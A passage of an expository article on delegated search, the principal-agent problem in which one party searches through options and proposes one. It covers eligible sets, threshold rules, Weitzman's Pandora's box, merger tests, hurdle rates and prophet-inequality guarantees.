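# Delegated search: getting an agent to look through options and propose a good one

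## What is delegated search, and where does it go wrong?

In delegated search, one party wants a solution to a problem and leaves another party to look for it. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. The agent explores the possibilities and proposes one candidate, which the principal accepts or rejects. The principal never sees the candidates the agent passed over. Economists have studied this arrangement for decades, and theoretical computer scientists took it up around 2018.

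*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) set out the version of the problem that computer scientists have built on since. Each option is worth x to the principal and y to the agent. The agent examines some options and shows the principal only one, his proposal. If she refuses it, both get zero. Before he starts, she may announce an eligible set, meaning the options she will accept.

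A firm with a post to fill, for instance, hires a recruiter, who calls people, reads files and sends over one name. The firm cares how well the person will do the job, while the recruiter cares about his fee, his time and perhaps his standing with the candidate. Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, treats the work of estate agents and insurance brokers as the same kind of problem, along with that of advocates thinking up a defence for a client, since looking for an idea is also a search. *The When and How of Delegated Search* describes firms that outsource the search for property and new technology as well as for staff.

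Companies that want to merge act like the agent, and the competition authority like the principal, although neither has hired the other. The companies may have several possible partners or ways to structure a deal, but the authority sees only the deal they file. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) starts from this case. Suppose one merger would raise profits by 9 and leave consumers worse off by 3, while another would raise profits by 5 and leave consumers better off by 3. An authority that weighs profits and consumer gains equally values the first at 6 and the second at 8. The companies care only about profit, so they file the first. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total, it approves this one without learning that the better one was possible.

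A company's head office often leaves a division to find an investment project. Head office wants shareholder value, but the division's manager enjoys running some projects more than others, and finding projects takes up his time. Armstrong and Vickers mention an odder case with the same structure, in which a person who expects her tastes to change may restrict now what she can choose later, so that she is the principal today and the agent in the future.

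An example with two candidates shows the conflict. Suppose a recruiter knows of a "steady" candidate, who is always available and is worth 1 to the firm and 2 to the recruiter. He also knows of a "star", who is worth 10 to the firm and 1 to the recruiter, and is available with probability 0.1. Only the recruiter finds out whether the star is available. If the firm accepts whomever he proposes, he always proposes the steady candidate, even when the star is available, and the firm gets 1. If the firm could choose for itself, it would take the star when available and the steady candidate otherwise, which is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. This is the first-best, which is what the principal would get if she searched herself with the agent's resources and made her own choice. Examples like this are common in the literature. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and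 Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) uses safe options worth 1 to the principal and 2 to the agent, and a risky option worth 1 to the agent and, with probability 1/4, 12 to the principal.

### Three separate difficulties

When the recruiter emails the firm the steady candidate's file, the firm can't tell from the email why he proposed that candidate. He may have found the star and kept quiet, or he may never have called the star. Or he may have known before he signed that the trade had hardly any stars this year, and taken the job anyway. These are different problems, and each needs a different remedy.

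A recruiter who found the star and kept quiet ranks the candidates differently from the firm. In the two-candidate example, looking costs nothing and both sides know the odds, so the fall from 1.9 to 1 comes entirely from his ranking. The conflict can be partial. Armstrong and Vickers write the principal's value as x = v + αy, where v is what matters only to her and α is the weight she puts on the agent's payoff, y. α is 1 for an authority that counts total welfare and 0 for one that counts only consumers. The authority in the merger example had α = 1 and still lost 2, because the principal's concern for the agent does not help much if the agent does not care about v.

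A recruiter who never calls the star saves himself effort, and the firm cannot observe how much he searched. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. It can arise even when the agent has no favourites. Ulbricht's agent cares only about his payment and the fixed cost of sampling each option, and the principal cannot observe how many he samples. A difference in preferences makes the problem worse. The star is worth 1 to the recruiter and turns up one time in ten, so he will not check if checking costs him more than 0.1, even if the firm has promised to hire only the star. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole describe a related tension inside companies: an agent with more effective control over decisions shows more initiative, but the principal loses control.

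The recruiter who knew that stars were scarce had hidden information, meaning that he knew something about the options before the contract was signed (economists call this adverse selection). This differs from the advantage any searcher gains by seeing his own finds. In the two-candidate example, the recruiter learns whether the star is available only after he starts searching, and beforehand the firm knows the odds as well as he does. A firm that faces hidden information doesn't know whether to expect a star one time in ten or one time in a hundred, so it can't tell how good a candidate to hold out for. *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers* (Bajoori and Wirtz, 2022) studies an expert with this advantage and a principal who cannot pay him. If she gives him the same rule whatever he knows, her best rule has thresholds that rise as the search goes on, because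 she keeps revising her belief about the prices on offer.

Distinguishing hidden effort from hidden information matters because the two interact. Ulbricht proves that if the principal can pay the agent and only one of these problems is present, a suitable contract achieves the first-best outcome. With both present, the agent almost always stops searching too early. When the principal sees a mediocre result, she cannot tell whether the market was poor or the search was short.

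House sales offer some evidence for this. Levitt and Syverson (2008), whose figures Ulbricht reports, compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, as one would expect if agents cut their clients' searches short. The gaps were larger where local housing was more varied and owners could learn less from their neighbours' sales, so agents' superior knowledge probably plays a part as well as their wish to save effort. Agents may own better houses in ways the data don't capture, but it is not obvious why better houses would take longer to sell.

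### What the models assume

Theorists who start from the same story can give quite different advice, usually because they make different assumptions about what the principal can see, pay, promise or bear.

Models differ in what the principal can verify about a proposal. Armstrong and Vickers let her verify both x and y for the chosen option, but nothing about the other options. This suits a merger filing, where an authority can estimate profits as well as consumers' gains. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also treat the case where she can judge only x. For example, a firm can interview a candidate but may not know how much the recruiter likes the placement. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, note that even x can be in doubt. An agent with a reputation to protect has reason not to lie, since the principal may find out once she adopts the option. But he can misdescribe the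 option in a one-off dealing, or where checking is expensive, as with a government policy.

A firm that hires a recruiter can write a contract with a fee or a bonus for results, but a principal sometimes cannot pay the agent. A competition authority can approve or block a merger, for example, but it cannot pay companies to propose a better one. Even an employer may avoid bonuses, because an agent who earns a bonus on one of several tasks may neglect the others. Without payments, the principal can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes.

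Announcing a rule does the principal little good unless she can keep to it. Suppose the firm declares that it will hire only the star, and the recruiter reports that there is none. The steady candidate is still available and worth 1, while an empty post is worth 0, so the firm now wants to drop its rule. A recruiter who expects this will report that there is no star whenever it suits him. Armstrong and Vickers state that their results need commitment, the ability to stick to an announced rule even when the principal would later prefer to break it.

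If the agent already has a fixed set of options, the principal need only worry about which one he shows her. If he bears a search cost for each option he examines, her rule also affects how hard he searches, or whether he searches at all. A model can count this cost against the agent alone or against the principal too. Kleinberg and Kleinberg subtract it from both payoffs, because they consider the effort waste from her point of view.

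Four of the models compare as follows. All of them grant the principal commitment.

| Model | What she can check | Payments | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Vickers | x and y of the chosen option | None | None in the basic model; the agent's effort in the search model |
| Kleinberg and Kleinberg | x always, y in some versions | None | None for a fixed number of draws; a cost per option in the version where he tests which options are feasible |
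| Ulbricht | x of the delivered option (the agent has no y of his own) | Yes | The same cost for every draw |
| Abdi and colleagues | x of whatever the agent submits | None | None |

An older theory of delegation, which Bengt Holmström began in the late 1970s, is similar but differs in what the principal doesn't know. The agent chooses a decision d, typically a number such as the size of a budget, and every value of d is feasible. The payoffs, x(d, θ) to the principal and y(d, θ) to the agent, also depend on a state of the world θ that only the agent observes. For example, head office can see that a manager asked for 4 million and knows he could have asked for 3, but it can't tell whether 4 is too much because only he knows the state of demand. In delegated search, head office can see how good the proposed project is but doesn't know what else the manager could have proposed. Holmström's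 principal controls the agent by limiting which decisions he can make, often to an interval, and Holmström showed that among intervals she should allow a wider one to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out when an interval is the best set she can choose, and found that close enough preferences are sufficient.

### Searching without an agent

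The first-best of 1.9 was easy to compute because looking was free. When looking isn't free, a person searching for herself has to decide what to look at, in what order, and when to stop. Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), and his solution is the usual benchmark for delegated search with costs.

He imagines closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value x. The searcher, whom he calls Pandora, knows the distribution of each prize, and the prizes are independent. Opening a box costs c. She may open as many as she likes, one at a time, and then keeps only the best prize she has found. The number of possible plans is enormous because her choice of which box to open next can depend on everything she has seen.

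Weitzman reduced each box to one number, its reservation price z, the solution of

E[(x − z)⁺] = c,

where (x − z)⁺ is the amount by which the prize exceeds z, or zero if it does not. Someone who already holds a prize worth exactly z is indifferent about paying c to open the box, because the expected improvement just covers the cost. With less than z in hand she would open it, and with more she would not. The optimal plan is to open boxes in descending order of z, and to stop as soon as the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. To compute z for one box she needs to know nothing about the others.

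*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) simplifies Weitzman's example of a research department choosing between two technologies by leaving out interest rates and delays. Box A holds 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to open. Box B holds 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and costs 20 to open. Box B should be opened first because it has the higher reservation price z: solving 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20 gives z = 140 for B, while 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15 gives z = 70 for A. This is true even though A is cheaper, safer and worth more on its own (77.5 − 15 = 62.5, against 48 − 20 = 28 for B).

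Pandora does better on average by opening B first. If she finds 240 there, she stops, since 240 is more than 70. If she finds nothing, she opens A and keeps what is there. Her expected result is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × (77.5 − 15) = 78. If she started with A, she would do best to open B as well whatever she found, because even with 100 in hand the gamble on B is worth 108. She would always pay both costs, 35 in all, and end with an average of 110 − 35 = 75. Starting with B is better by 3 because it gives her a one-in-five chance of finding the 240 first and saving the 15 it costs to open A.

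Only the upper part of a box's distribution affects its place in the queue. If the 55 in box A became 0, its reservation price would still be 70, though the box would be worth far less. The reason to open a box early is that its prize might end the search, and a bad prize never does. So boxes with a small chance of a big prize tend to come first.

Beyhaghi and Cai also set out a later proof of the rule, by Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, which replaces costly boxes with free ones. The proof caps each prize at its box's reservation price, so A now holds 55 or 70, and B holds 140 or nothing. No search of the real boxes can earn more on average than the expected maximum of these capped prizes, and Weitzman's rule earns exactly that, which here is again 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78. Weitzman warned that the rule does not readily generalise, for instance to correlated prizes or to a searcher with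 a deadline.

For a box that succeeds with probability p and is otherwise empty, the equation gives z = x − c/p. Both candidates fit this form. Suppose finding out whether the star is available costs 0.05 and confirming the steady candidate costs nothing. For the firm, the star's reservation price is 10 − 0.05/0.1 = 9.5 and the steady candidate's is 1, so it would check the star first and net 1.85 on average. As Kleinberg and Kleinberg point out, an agent who bears the costs faces the same boxes with y in place of x. For the recruiter, the star's reservation price is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the steady candidate's is 2, so he checks the steady candidate first and stops there, and the firm gets 1.

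## Which proposals should the principal refuse?

A firm that hires whomever the recruiter proposes gets the candidate he likes best. If the firm cannot pay him to propose someone else, it can still announce beforehand which candidates it will refuse, which gives him a reason to consider people other than his favourite. Refusing too few leaves the firm with his favourites, but refusing too many can leave the post empty. Armstrong and Vickers worked out which proposals to refuse in a 2008 manuscript, published in *Econometrica* in 2010.

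The basic model leaves out payments and search costs. The agent already has his options, and the principal does not know how many, because the number is random. Each option is an independent draw of a pair (x, y) from a distribution that she knows. He would not propose something that makes him worse off, so y is never negative, but x may be. She announces her eligible set before he sees his options. He then proposes the eligible option with the highest y, and she can check only that one. If he has no eligible option, both get zero.

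### The merger test

In the merger example, an authority that approved any merger with a positive total got the deal that cost consumers 3, for a total of 6. Suppose it instead applies a consumer-welfare test, which blocks any merger that leaves consumers worse off. The companies then have to file their other deal, and the total is 8. So an authority that cares only about the total can raise it by applying a test that ignores profits.

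The consumer test does harm when the companies have nothing better to file. If the only possible deal is the one that costs consumers 3, the authority blocks it and loses 6. Suppose the companies always have that deal and also have the better one with probability q. The total-welfare test yields 6 for any q, because the companies never file the better deal under it. The consumer test yields 8q, so it does better if q is above 3/4.

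Many economists think that competition authorities should aim at total welfare, but in most jurisdictions they look mainly at consumers. The example gives a reason for that practice which holds even if consumers matter no more than shareholders. The reason doesn't always apply, though. Armstrong and Vickers repeat a warning from the economists Farrell and Katz that mergers between competitors that save only fixed costs can only hurt consumers. A consumer test would therefore block all of them, including those whose savings outweigh the harm.

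### Why one proposal is enough

If the authority can check only the merger it ends up approving, a more elaborate procedure will do no better than an eligible set. For example, it would gain nothing by demanding a full list of possible mergers and using a formula to choose among them.

The recruiter example shows why. If the firm asks the recruiter for a list of everyone available and promises to hire the best person on it, he leaves the star off. The firm might then try to make him show some work by refusing to consider the steady candidate unless the list has at least five names. He can make up the other four, because the firm checks only the person it hires.

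Armstrong and Vickers argue the general case in the same way. Under any rule by which the principal picks one option from the agent's list, an option is obtainable if some list would get it chosen. The agent finds his favourite obtainable option among those he really has and writes a list that gets it chosen. The principal would get the same result if she announced the obtainable options as her eligible set and let him propose one.

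Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a version that covers any kind of message, not only lists. The principal has a rule that turns each possible message into a chosen option or into nothing. If the rule picks an option the agent hasn't found, she gets nothing and he is penalized, so he has no reason to send such a message. Let R be the set of all options that can result when he responds to her rule as well as he can. Now suppose she scraps the rule, asks for a single proposal, and accepts it if it belongs to R. He could gain from the change only by proposing an option in R that he likes better than the one he would have got before. But he could have got that option under the old rule by sending a different message, and he chose not to. So he proposes what he would have got anyway, and the outcome is the same as under the old rule, whatever he has found.

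The equivalence covers only rules that don't involve chance. A principal who can commit to accepting some proposals with a probability between 0 and 1 may do better. The equivalence also fails if she can easily inspect every option that the agent lists. If she knows that he has exactly two, for example, she can insist on seeing both and take the one she prefers, which is the first-best. Armstrong and Vickers think this is implausible, because a principal seldom knows how many options there are, and an agent can hide one if she doesn't. He can also add a decoy. For example, a company with one merger in mind could submit it along with a second version that is slightly worse for both itself and consumers.

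### Where to set the bar

The principal's best policy is a threshold rule, in which she sets a bar b(y) for each y and accepts a proposal if its x is at least b(y). The agent looks only at y when he chooses among eligible options, so his behaviour depends on what share of the options at each level of y she accepts, not on which ones. For any given share, she does best to accept the options with the highest x.

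When looking costs nothing, as before, how high the firm should set the bar in the two-candidate example depends on how likely the star is to be available. If the firm refuses the steady candidate, the recruiter proposes the star whenever the star is available, which is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the firm on average. The steady candidate is also worth 1, so the firm does equally well whether or not it accepts him. If the star were available with probability 0.2, refusing the steady candidate would be worth 2, so the firm should refuse him. With probability 0.05, refusing him would be worth only 0.5, so the firm should accept him.

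Armstrong and Vickers's condition applies this comparison to every point on the bar. Suppose that the agent's favourite eligible option lies exactly on the bar, so that it is worth b(y) to the principal and y to him. If she refused it, he would propose his next favourite eligible option, or nothing if he had none. The bar is right when

b(y) = the expected value to her of what he would propose next,

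with zero counted for the cases where he has nothing left. If the bar were lower than this, she would be accepting borderline options that she would do better to refuse. If it were higher, she would be refusing options that beat what she could expect in their place.

Calculating the right-hand side requires an assumption about how many options the agent has. The easiest case is a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the usual model for counts of independent events. It is useful here because the principal learns nothing about how many other options there are when she learns of one.

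Now compare a borderline option at y with one at a slightly higher level, y + dy. If she refuses the higher one, the agent's remaining choices are the same as they would be after a refusal at y, except that he may also have an eligible option in the narrow strip between the two levels. The chance of that is μ f(y) Pr(x ≥ b(y)) dy, where f is the density of y and the probability is for options at that level of y. If he has an option in the strip, he will propose it, and it will on average be worth more to her than b(y), because every eligible option there lies on the bar or above it. So the bar rises with y at the rate

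b′(y) = μ f(y) E[(x − b(y))⁺ | y], starting from b(0) = 0.

The same expectation appears in Weitzman's equation for the reservation price, but here it determines how steeply the bar rises. The bar starts at zero because the agent proposes an option worth nothing to him only when he has no other eligible option, so the principal would get nothing if she refused it.

Armstrong and Vickers solve the equation for a simple case. x is uniform between −1 and 1, y is uniform between 0 and 1, the two are independent, and the principal puts no weight on the agent's payoff. Then E[(x − b)⁺] = (1 − b)²/4, so b′ = μ(1 − b)²/4, and the solution is

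b(y) = μy / (4 + μy).

If the agent has two options on average (μ = 2), the principal should refuse an option worth less to her than 0.11 if the agent values it at 0.25, 0.2 if he values it at 0.5, and 0.33 if he values it at 1. If he has four options on average, these thresholds rise to 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5. So with μ = 2, she accepts an option worth 0.15 to her if the agent values it at 0.25, but refuses it if he values it at 0.5.

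The principal has more reason to refuse an option worth 0.15 to her when the agent values it highly than when he hardly cares for it. She loses 0.15 in either case if he has nothing else to propose. But if he values his favourite highly, he may well have others to propose next, and these are worth more than 0.15 to her on average. If he hardly cares for his favourite, he has few lower-valued options to propose instead.

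The same reasoning explains why she refuses some options that would benefit her. Suppose she starts with what Armstrong and Vickers call the naive rule, which accepts every option with x above zero, and then raises the minimum x slightly at some y. She loses only options that were worth almost nothing to her. The agent sometimes proposes another eligible option instead, and on average that one is worth clearly more than nothing to her. So a small rise always improves on the naive rule, as long as the agent sometimes has more than one option.

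The table gives the principal's expected payoff in the uniform case under several rules, for three values of μ.

| Her rule | μ = 2 | μ = 4 | μ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept whatever is good for her (x ≥ 0) | 0.316 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| The best single bar, the same for every y | 0.330 | 0.491 | 0.903 |
| The bar μy/(4 + μy) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.926 |
| First-best | 0.368 | 0.568 | 0.960 |

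If the principal accepts every proposal, the agent's favourite is as likely to hurt her as to help her. If she accepts every proposal that benefits her, she never gets more than 0.5 on average, however many options he has, because he picks among the beneficial options by his own taste and their average value to her is 0.5. Extra options help her only if she sets a higher standard. With fifty options on average, a demanding rule almost doubles her payoff and brings her close to the first-best.

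Most of the gain comes from refusing mediocre options, and little comes from varying the bar with y. When μ = 4, a single bar of 0.35 gives the principal 0.491, compared with 0.5 under the best rule. That is reassuring if she cannot tell how much the agent likes a proposal, because she can then use only a single bar. However, the uniform case is a mild one because x and y are unrelated. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main theorem covers what a single bar guarantees in the worst case.

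The principal's expected payoff under the best rule, μ/(4 + μ), is also the least she should accept from an option that gives the agent his highest possible payoff, y = 1. If she refuses that option, the agent falls back on his others, which in the Poisson case have the same distribution as a fresh set. Refusing therefore gives her an expected payoff of μ/(4 + μ).

### What moves the bar

In the Poisson case, the principal sets a higher bar at every y when μ, the agent's average number of options, is higher. As μ grows without limit, she comes to accept only the options that are best for her, and as μ shrinks towards zero, she comes to accept everything that is good for her. Armstrong and Vickers prove a similar result for other distributions. Under a regularity condition, the principal should accept a smaller share of options if the agent gains an additional, independent source of them.

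That condition rules out cases like the following. Suppose the agent usually has no options and occasionally has exactly two. Whenever he proposes something, the principal knows he had two, so she sets the bar as if he always had two. If he is certain to get one more option, he usually has one and occasionally has three. His proposal is then very likely his only option, so she should accept almost anything that is good for her. She should be less strict even though he has more options, because her bar depends on how many alternatives he is likely to have when he makes a proposal, and that number need not rise with his average number of options.

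The bar also depends on whether the principal and the agent tend to like the same options. In an example from Armstrong and Vickers, x follows an exponential distribution, so every option is good for her. With μ = 2 and no relation between x and y, she still accepts only half of the options in the middle of the agent's range and a third of those he likes best. She accepts a larger share if the options he likes tend to be better for her, since his favourites are then a fair guide to hers, and a smaller share if they tend to be worse for her.

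When x and y are unrelated and the principal puts no weight on the agent's payoff, she needs to know little about his tastes. Her expected payoff is the same for every continuous distribution of y, because only his ranking of the options affects what he proposes. For example, a head office can set the same bar for a project that a manager prefers to 80 per cent of the others, whether the project would bring him a slightly nicer office or a promotion.

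The principal should accept a larger share of options the more she cares about the agent's payoff (the higher α is in x = v + αy), much as in Holmström's model. In the merger case, v is the gain to consumers and y is the gain in profit. With v uniform between −1 and 1 and y uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest v she should accept is zero for every y when μ = 4α.

So if the companies have four possible mergers on average, an authority that wants to maximise total welfare (α = 1) should apply a pure consumer-welfare test. Total welfare then averages 1.00, compared with 0.84 if the authority approves every merger that raises total welfare. The consumer-welfare test loses this advantage when there are few possible mergers. With one on average, total welfare is 0.41 under the consumer-welfare test and 0.43 under the total-welfare test.

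The best rule lies between the two tests when μ is below 4, and is stricter than either when μ is above 4. With two possible mergers on average, the authority should allow the most profitable merger to cost consumers up to 0.30, while the total-welfare test would allow up to 1. With ten, it should require the most profitable merger to benefit consumers by at least 0.36. This suggests that a competition authority should be more lenient when a company has only one plausible buyer than when it has a dozen, even if the two deals look the same. Authorities could estimate the number of plausible buyers only roughly, and companies would have an incentive to understate it.

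### Do firms refuse good projects?

A firm's cost of capital is the return its investors require, and its hurdle rate is the return a project must promise before head office approves it. In textbooks the two are equal, because any project that returns more than the cost of capital adds value. Armstrong and Vickers conclude from their model that a chief executive who leaves the choice of project to a manager should not generally approve everything above the cost of capital.

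Surveys of chief financial officers fit the prediction. Barry, Carlin and colleagues (2024), in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, report that nearly 80 per cent of CFOs use a hurdle rate above their firm's cost of capital. John R. Graham of Duke University, a co-author, puts the average gap at 6.6 percentage points. With that gap, a firm whose cost of capital is 9 per cent would turn down a project that promised a 14 per cent return.

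In contrast, AFP (2026), an association of corporate finance staff, surveyed 295 practitioners in October 2025 and found that 62 per cent of organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate. The other 38 per cent, mostly smaller or privately held firms, set it higher. The results may differ partly because the CFO surveys ask for the cost of capital and the hurdle rate as separate numbers, so a gap appears even if a firm has no stated policy of having one. Even on AFP's lower figure, more than a third of firms turn down some projects that would return more than their cost of capital.

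They may do so for reasons unrelated to managers' preferences. About 60 per cent of CFOs who explained their gap said it helps them prioritise projects, and more than half mentioned risk or uncertainty about the true cost of capital. Prioritising is close to what Armstrong and Vickers have in mind, since a firm that turns down a decent project hopes for a better one. But a firm short of money or managers would do the same even if its managers wanted exactly what head office wants. Smaller firms, which tend to be short of both, have larger gaps.

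Barry and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on bargaining with outsiders. A firm that wants to build a plant has to negotiate the price of the land. If head office has told the manager that the project must earn 15 per cent, he will walk away from a price that he would have accepted at 9 per cent, and the landowner may give way. John Barry calls the hurdle rate "a line in the sand" in Franklin's *New research shows how firms use hurdle rates differently in practice*. The firm loses some worthwhile projects but pays less for those it does, and in the model the gain can exceed the loss, even if the firm raised the rate for some other reason.

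In both explanations the firm gives up some good projects to get better terms on the rest. The improvement comes from the manager's other projects in Armstrong and Vickers's model, and from the landowner accepting less in the bargaining explanation. Some evidence supports the bargaining explanation specifically. Firms that already have strong bargaining power use elevated hurdle rates less, as Barry and colleagues predict, and Armstrong and Vickers's model would not explain that. Barry and colleagues also find that realised returns cluster just above the hurdle rate, with about 9 per cent of observations in the half-point above it and about 3.5 per cent in the half-point below. Managers evidently adjust their projects to the rule, but both explanations require this, so the clustering doesn't favour either one.

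Chen and Jiang (2004), in *Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information*, give another explanation for hurdle rates, in which the manager has no private information. He gets part of a project's profit, and a higher hurdle gives him more reason to collect information about his projects. The firm weighs the value of that information against the good projects it has to turn down.

So high hurdle rates are consistent with the model but are not strong evidence for it. A sharper test would use the model's prediction that b(y) rises with y. If head offices demand more from projects that managers personally want, such as a larger division or a prestigious acquisition, that would favour Armstrong and Vickers's model over scarce capital and tough bargaining, which give no reason for the difference. The CFO surveys cannot test this because they record only one hurdle rate per firm.

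### Do agents resent restrictions?

The agent in the model does not mind being restricted and proposes the eligible option that is best for him. Armstrong and Vickers acknowledge that real agents may react differently, and cite an experiment by two economists.

In that experiment, which Kosfeld and Falk (2006) describe in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, the principal could impose a minimum level of performance before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when she imposed one. More control did not steadily raise or lower her payoff. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

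*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025) repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. *Finding the Cost of Control* (2013) reports a large laboratory experiment in which control hurt principals only when agents already had a norm of working hard, the principal imposed the control on her own and it weighed unequally on the agent, the control was too weak to raise effort much, and the agent did not himself use control when he played the principal.

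A merger authority is far from these conditions, because companies don't habitually file the merger that suits consumers best, and a company that resents the rules still wants its deal approved. A head office may be closer to them. If its managers are used to proposing projects that serve the company, a mild restriction that applies only to them could lose head office more goodwill than it gains in control. The harm depends on what the manager can withhold. In Armstrong and Vickers's basic model, he already has his projects, and he also hurts himself if he withholds one out of resentment. But a manager who has to find projects can respond by searching less.

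## How much does the principal lose by not searching herself?

A head office that sets the best possible bar still gets less than it would by choosing from the manager's full list. In Armstrong and Vickers's uniform case the difference was small. With four projects on average, head office got 0.50 instead of 0.57. But the manager's tastes in that case were unrelated to head office's, so it doesn't show how much a principal could lose if the agent wants the opposite of what she wants.

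Kleinberg and Kleinberg showed that if the agent makes a fixed number of free draws and the principal sets the right minimum for x, she gets on average at least half of the first-best, whatever the agent wants. She can set this minimum without knowing his tastes.

In their model, the agent draws n options independently from one distribution of nonnegative pairs (x, y), and both sides know n and the distribution. As before, he proposes the eligible option with the highest y. Her first-best is E[x*], where x* is the highest x among the n options. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, use the name delegation gap for the share of the first-best that she can secure in the worst case. Despite the name, a larger gap is better for her.

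### Turning a ranking into a queue

Suppose a recruiter has found four people who, from his favourite to his least favourite, are worth 4, 7, 9 and 2 to the firm. The firm has announced that it will hire anyone worth at least 6. He can't place his favourite, so he proposes the person worth 7, and the firm never hears of the one worth 9.

Now suppose the firm sees the same four people one at a time, in the recruiter's order, and must hire or dismiss each on the spot. If it hires the first person worth at least 6, it dismisses the 4 and hires the 7, just as before. The two procedures would give the same result for any four people and any minimum.

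Hiring on the spot is a well-known problem in probability. A gambler sees values one at a time, knowing the distribution of each, and must take a value when it comes or pass it up for good. A prophet who knows all the values in advance takes the highest. A prophet inequality guarantees that the gambler can expect at least a fixed share of what the prophet expects. Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved the original one in the 1970s, with a share of one half, as Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2018) recount in *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities*.

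Kleinberg and Kleinberg connect the two problems by converting each y into an arrival time between 0 and 1, for example t = e^(−y), so that the options the agent likes more arrive earlier. The agent's favourite eligible option is then the earliest arrival that passes the test, which is the option a gambler applying the same test would take. The test therefore guarantees the principal any share that it guarantees the gambler. The delegated search itself involves no sequence, since the agent sees all his options at once and the principal sees only the one he proposes.

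The principal's problem is harder than an ordinary gambler's, though. A gambler who has passed up nine of ten values can take the tenth whatever it is, but the principal doesn't know what the agent skipped, so she has to fix her test in advance.

The options may also arrive in an order that is bad for the principal. The order is the agent's ranking, and a recruiter might put the worst candidates first, perhaps because weak hires soon leave and bring him another fee. Bechtel and Dughmi point to the case where x + y is the same for every option, so the agent always proposes the worst option that the principal will accept. A guarantee that covers every agent must therefore hold even if an opponent who has seen all the values orders them to hurt the gambler. Computer scientists call this opponent the almighty adversary.

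### Why she can count on half

In *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, Samuel-Cahn (1984) proved that the gambler can get his half with a very simple rule. He takes the first value that reaches the median of x*, which is the level that the best value has an even chance of reaching. The proof is short and works for any order of arrival.

Let θ be any minimum for x, and let p be the probability that at least one option reaches it. Let S be the expected total excess over θ, which is the sum over all n options of E[(x − θ)⁺]. The best option is worth at most θ plus its own excess, and its excess is no more than the total, so

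E[x*] ≤ θ + S.

The principal gets at least θ whenever some option passes, which is worth pθ. She also gets some of the excess. Take any one option and consider the cases in which none of the others passes. If this one passes, the agent has to propose it, however little he likes it, because it is all he has. The chance that none of the others passes is at least 1 − p, the chance that no option passes at all. It is also independent of the value of this option, because the draws are independent. So each option contributes at least 1 − p times its expected excess, and two options never contribute at once. In total,

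her payoff ≥ pθ + (1 − p)S.

At the median p = 1/2, which makes her payoff at least (θ + S)/2, and this is at least half of E[x*].

The proof makes no assumption about y. It counts the excess toward her payoff only when the agent has no choice, and otherwise assumes that he gives her the minimum. So it holds whether the agent is indifferent, shares some of her tastes, or wants to hurt her.

If x can take some values with positive probability, the chance of reaching the median may be well above one half. Samuel-Cahn showed that either "at least the median" or "more than the median" then secures at least half of the first-best. In the two-candidate example, the steady candidate, worth 1, is the best nine times out of ten, so the median is 1. A rule of "at least 1" admits both candidates, and a rule of "more than 1" admits only the star. Each rule is worth 1 to the firm, which is more than half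 of the first-best, 0.95.

Thresholds other than the median also work. Correa and colleagues present a proof by Kleinberg and Weinberg in which θ is half of E[x*]. Then S is at least θ, because θ + S is at least E[x*], and so pθ + (1 − p)S is at least θ for any p. Abdi and colleagues use a balanced threshold, at which S equals θ, so the first-best is at most 2θ and the principal gets at least θ. Neither threshold needs special treatment of ties. In the example both are within 0.01 of 0.95, and with either one the firm accepts both candidates.

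To set any of the three, the principal needs to know n and the distribution of x. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that it matters more for her to know how much the agent has searched than how much he likes his proposal. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee her any fixed share.

The proof requires the options' values to her to be independent of one another. Abdi and colleagues show in a 2026 paper that the guarantee of half still holds even if y depends on every x in an arbitrary way, but they also assume this independence.

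When the availability of different options is correlated, the principal isn't guaranteed a good share of what she would get by searching herself. Suppose a recruiter proposes candidates to a firm, and candidates come in nine grades worth 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The recruiter always has someone of the lowest grade. He can have someone of a higher grade only if he has someone of the grade below, and then the probability is 1/2. He prefers lower grades. A firm that could see his list would hire the highest grade on it, which is worth 10 on average. If the firm instead sets a minimum grade, the recruiter proposes someone exactly at the minimum or nobody. The firm then gets 2 on average whatever minimum it sets, because raising the minimum by one grade doubles the value of a hire and halves the chance of one. With more grades, the firm would get an even smaller share of what it could get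 by seeing the list.

### Why she can't count on more than half

In the two-candidate example, the firm gets 1 on average whether it accepts both candidates or only one. The first-best is 1.9, so the best rule gets the firm 53 per cent of that.

Let the star be worth H instead of 10, and available with probability 1/H instead of 0.1. The star alone is still worth 1 on average, and so is the steady candidate, so the best rule still gives the firm 1. The first-best is

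(1/H) × H + (1 − 1/H) × 1 = 2 − 1/H.

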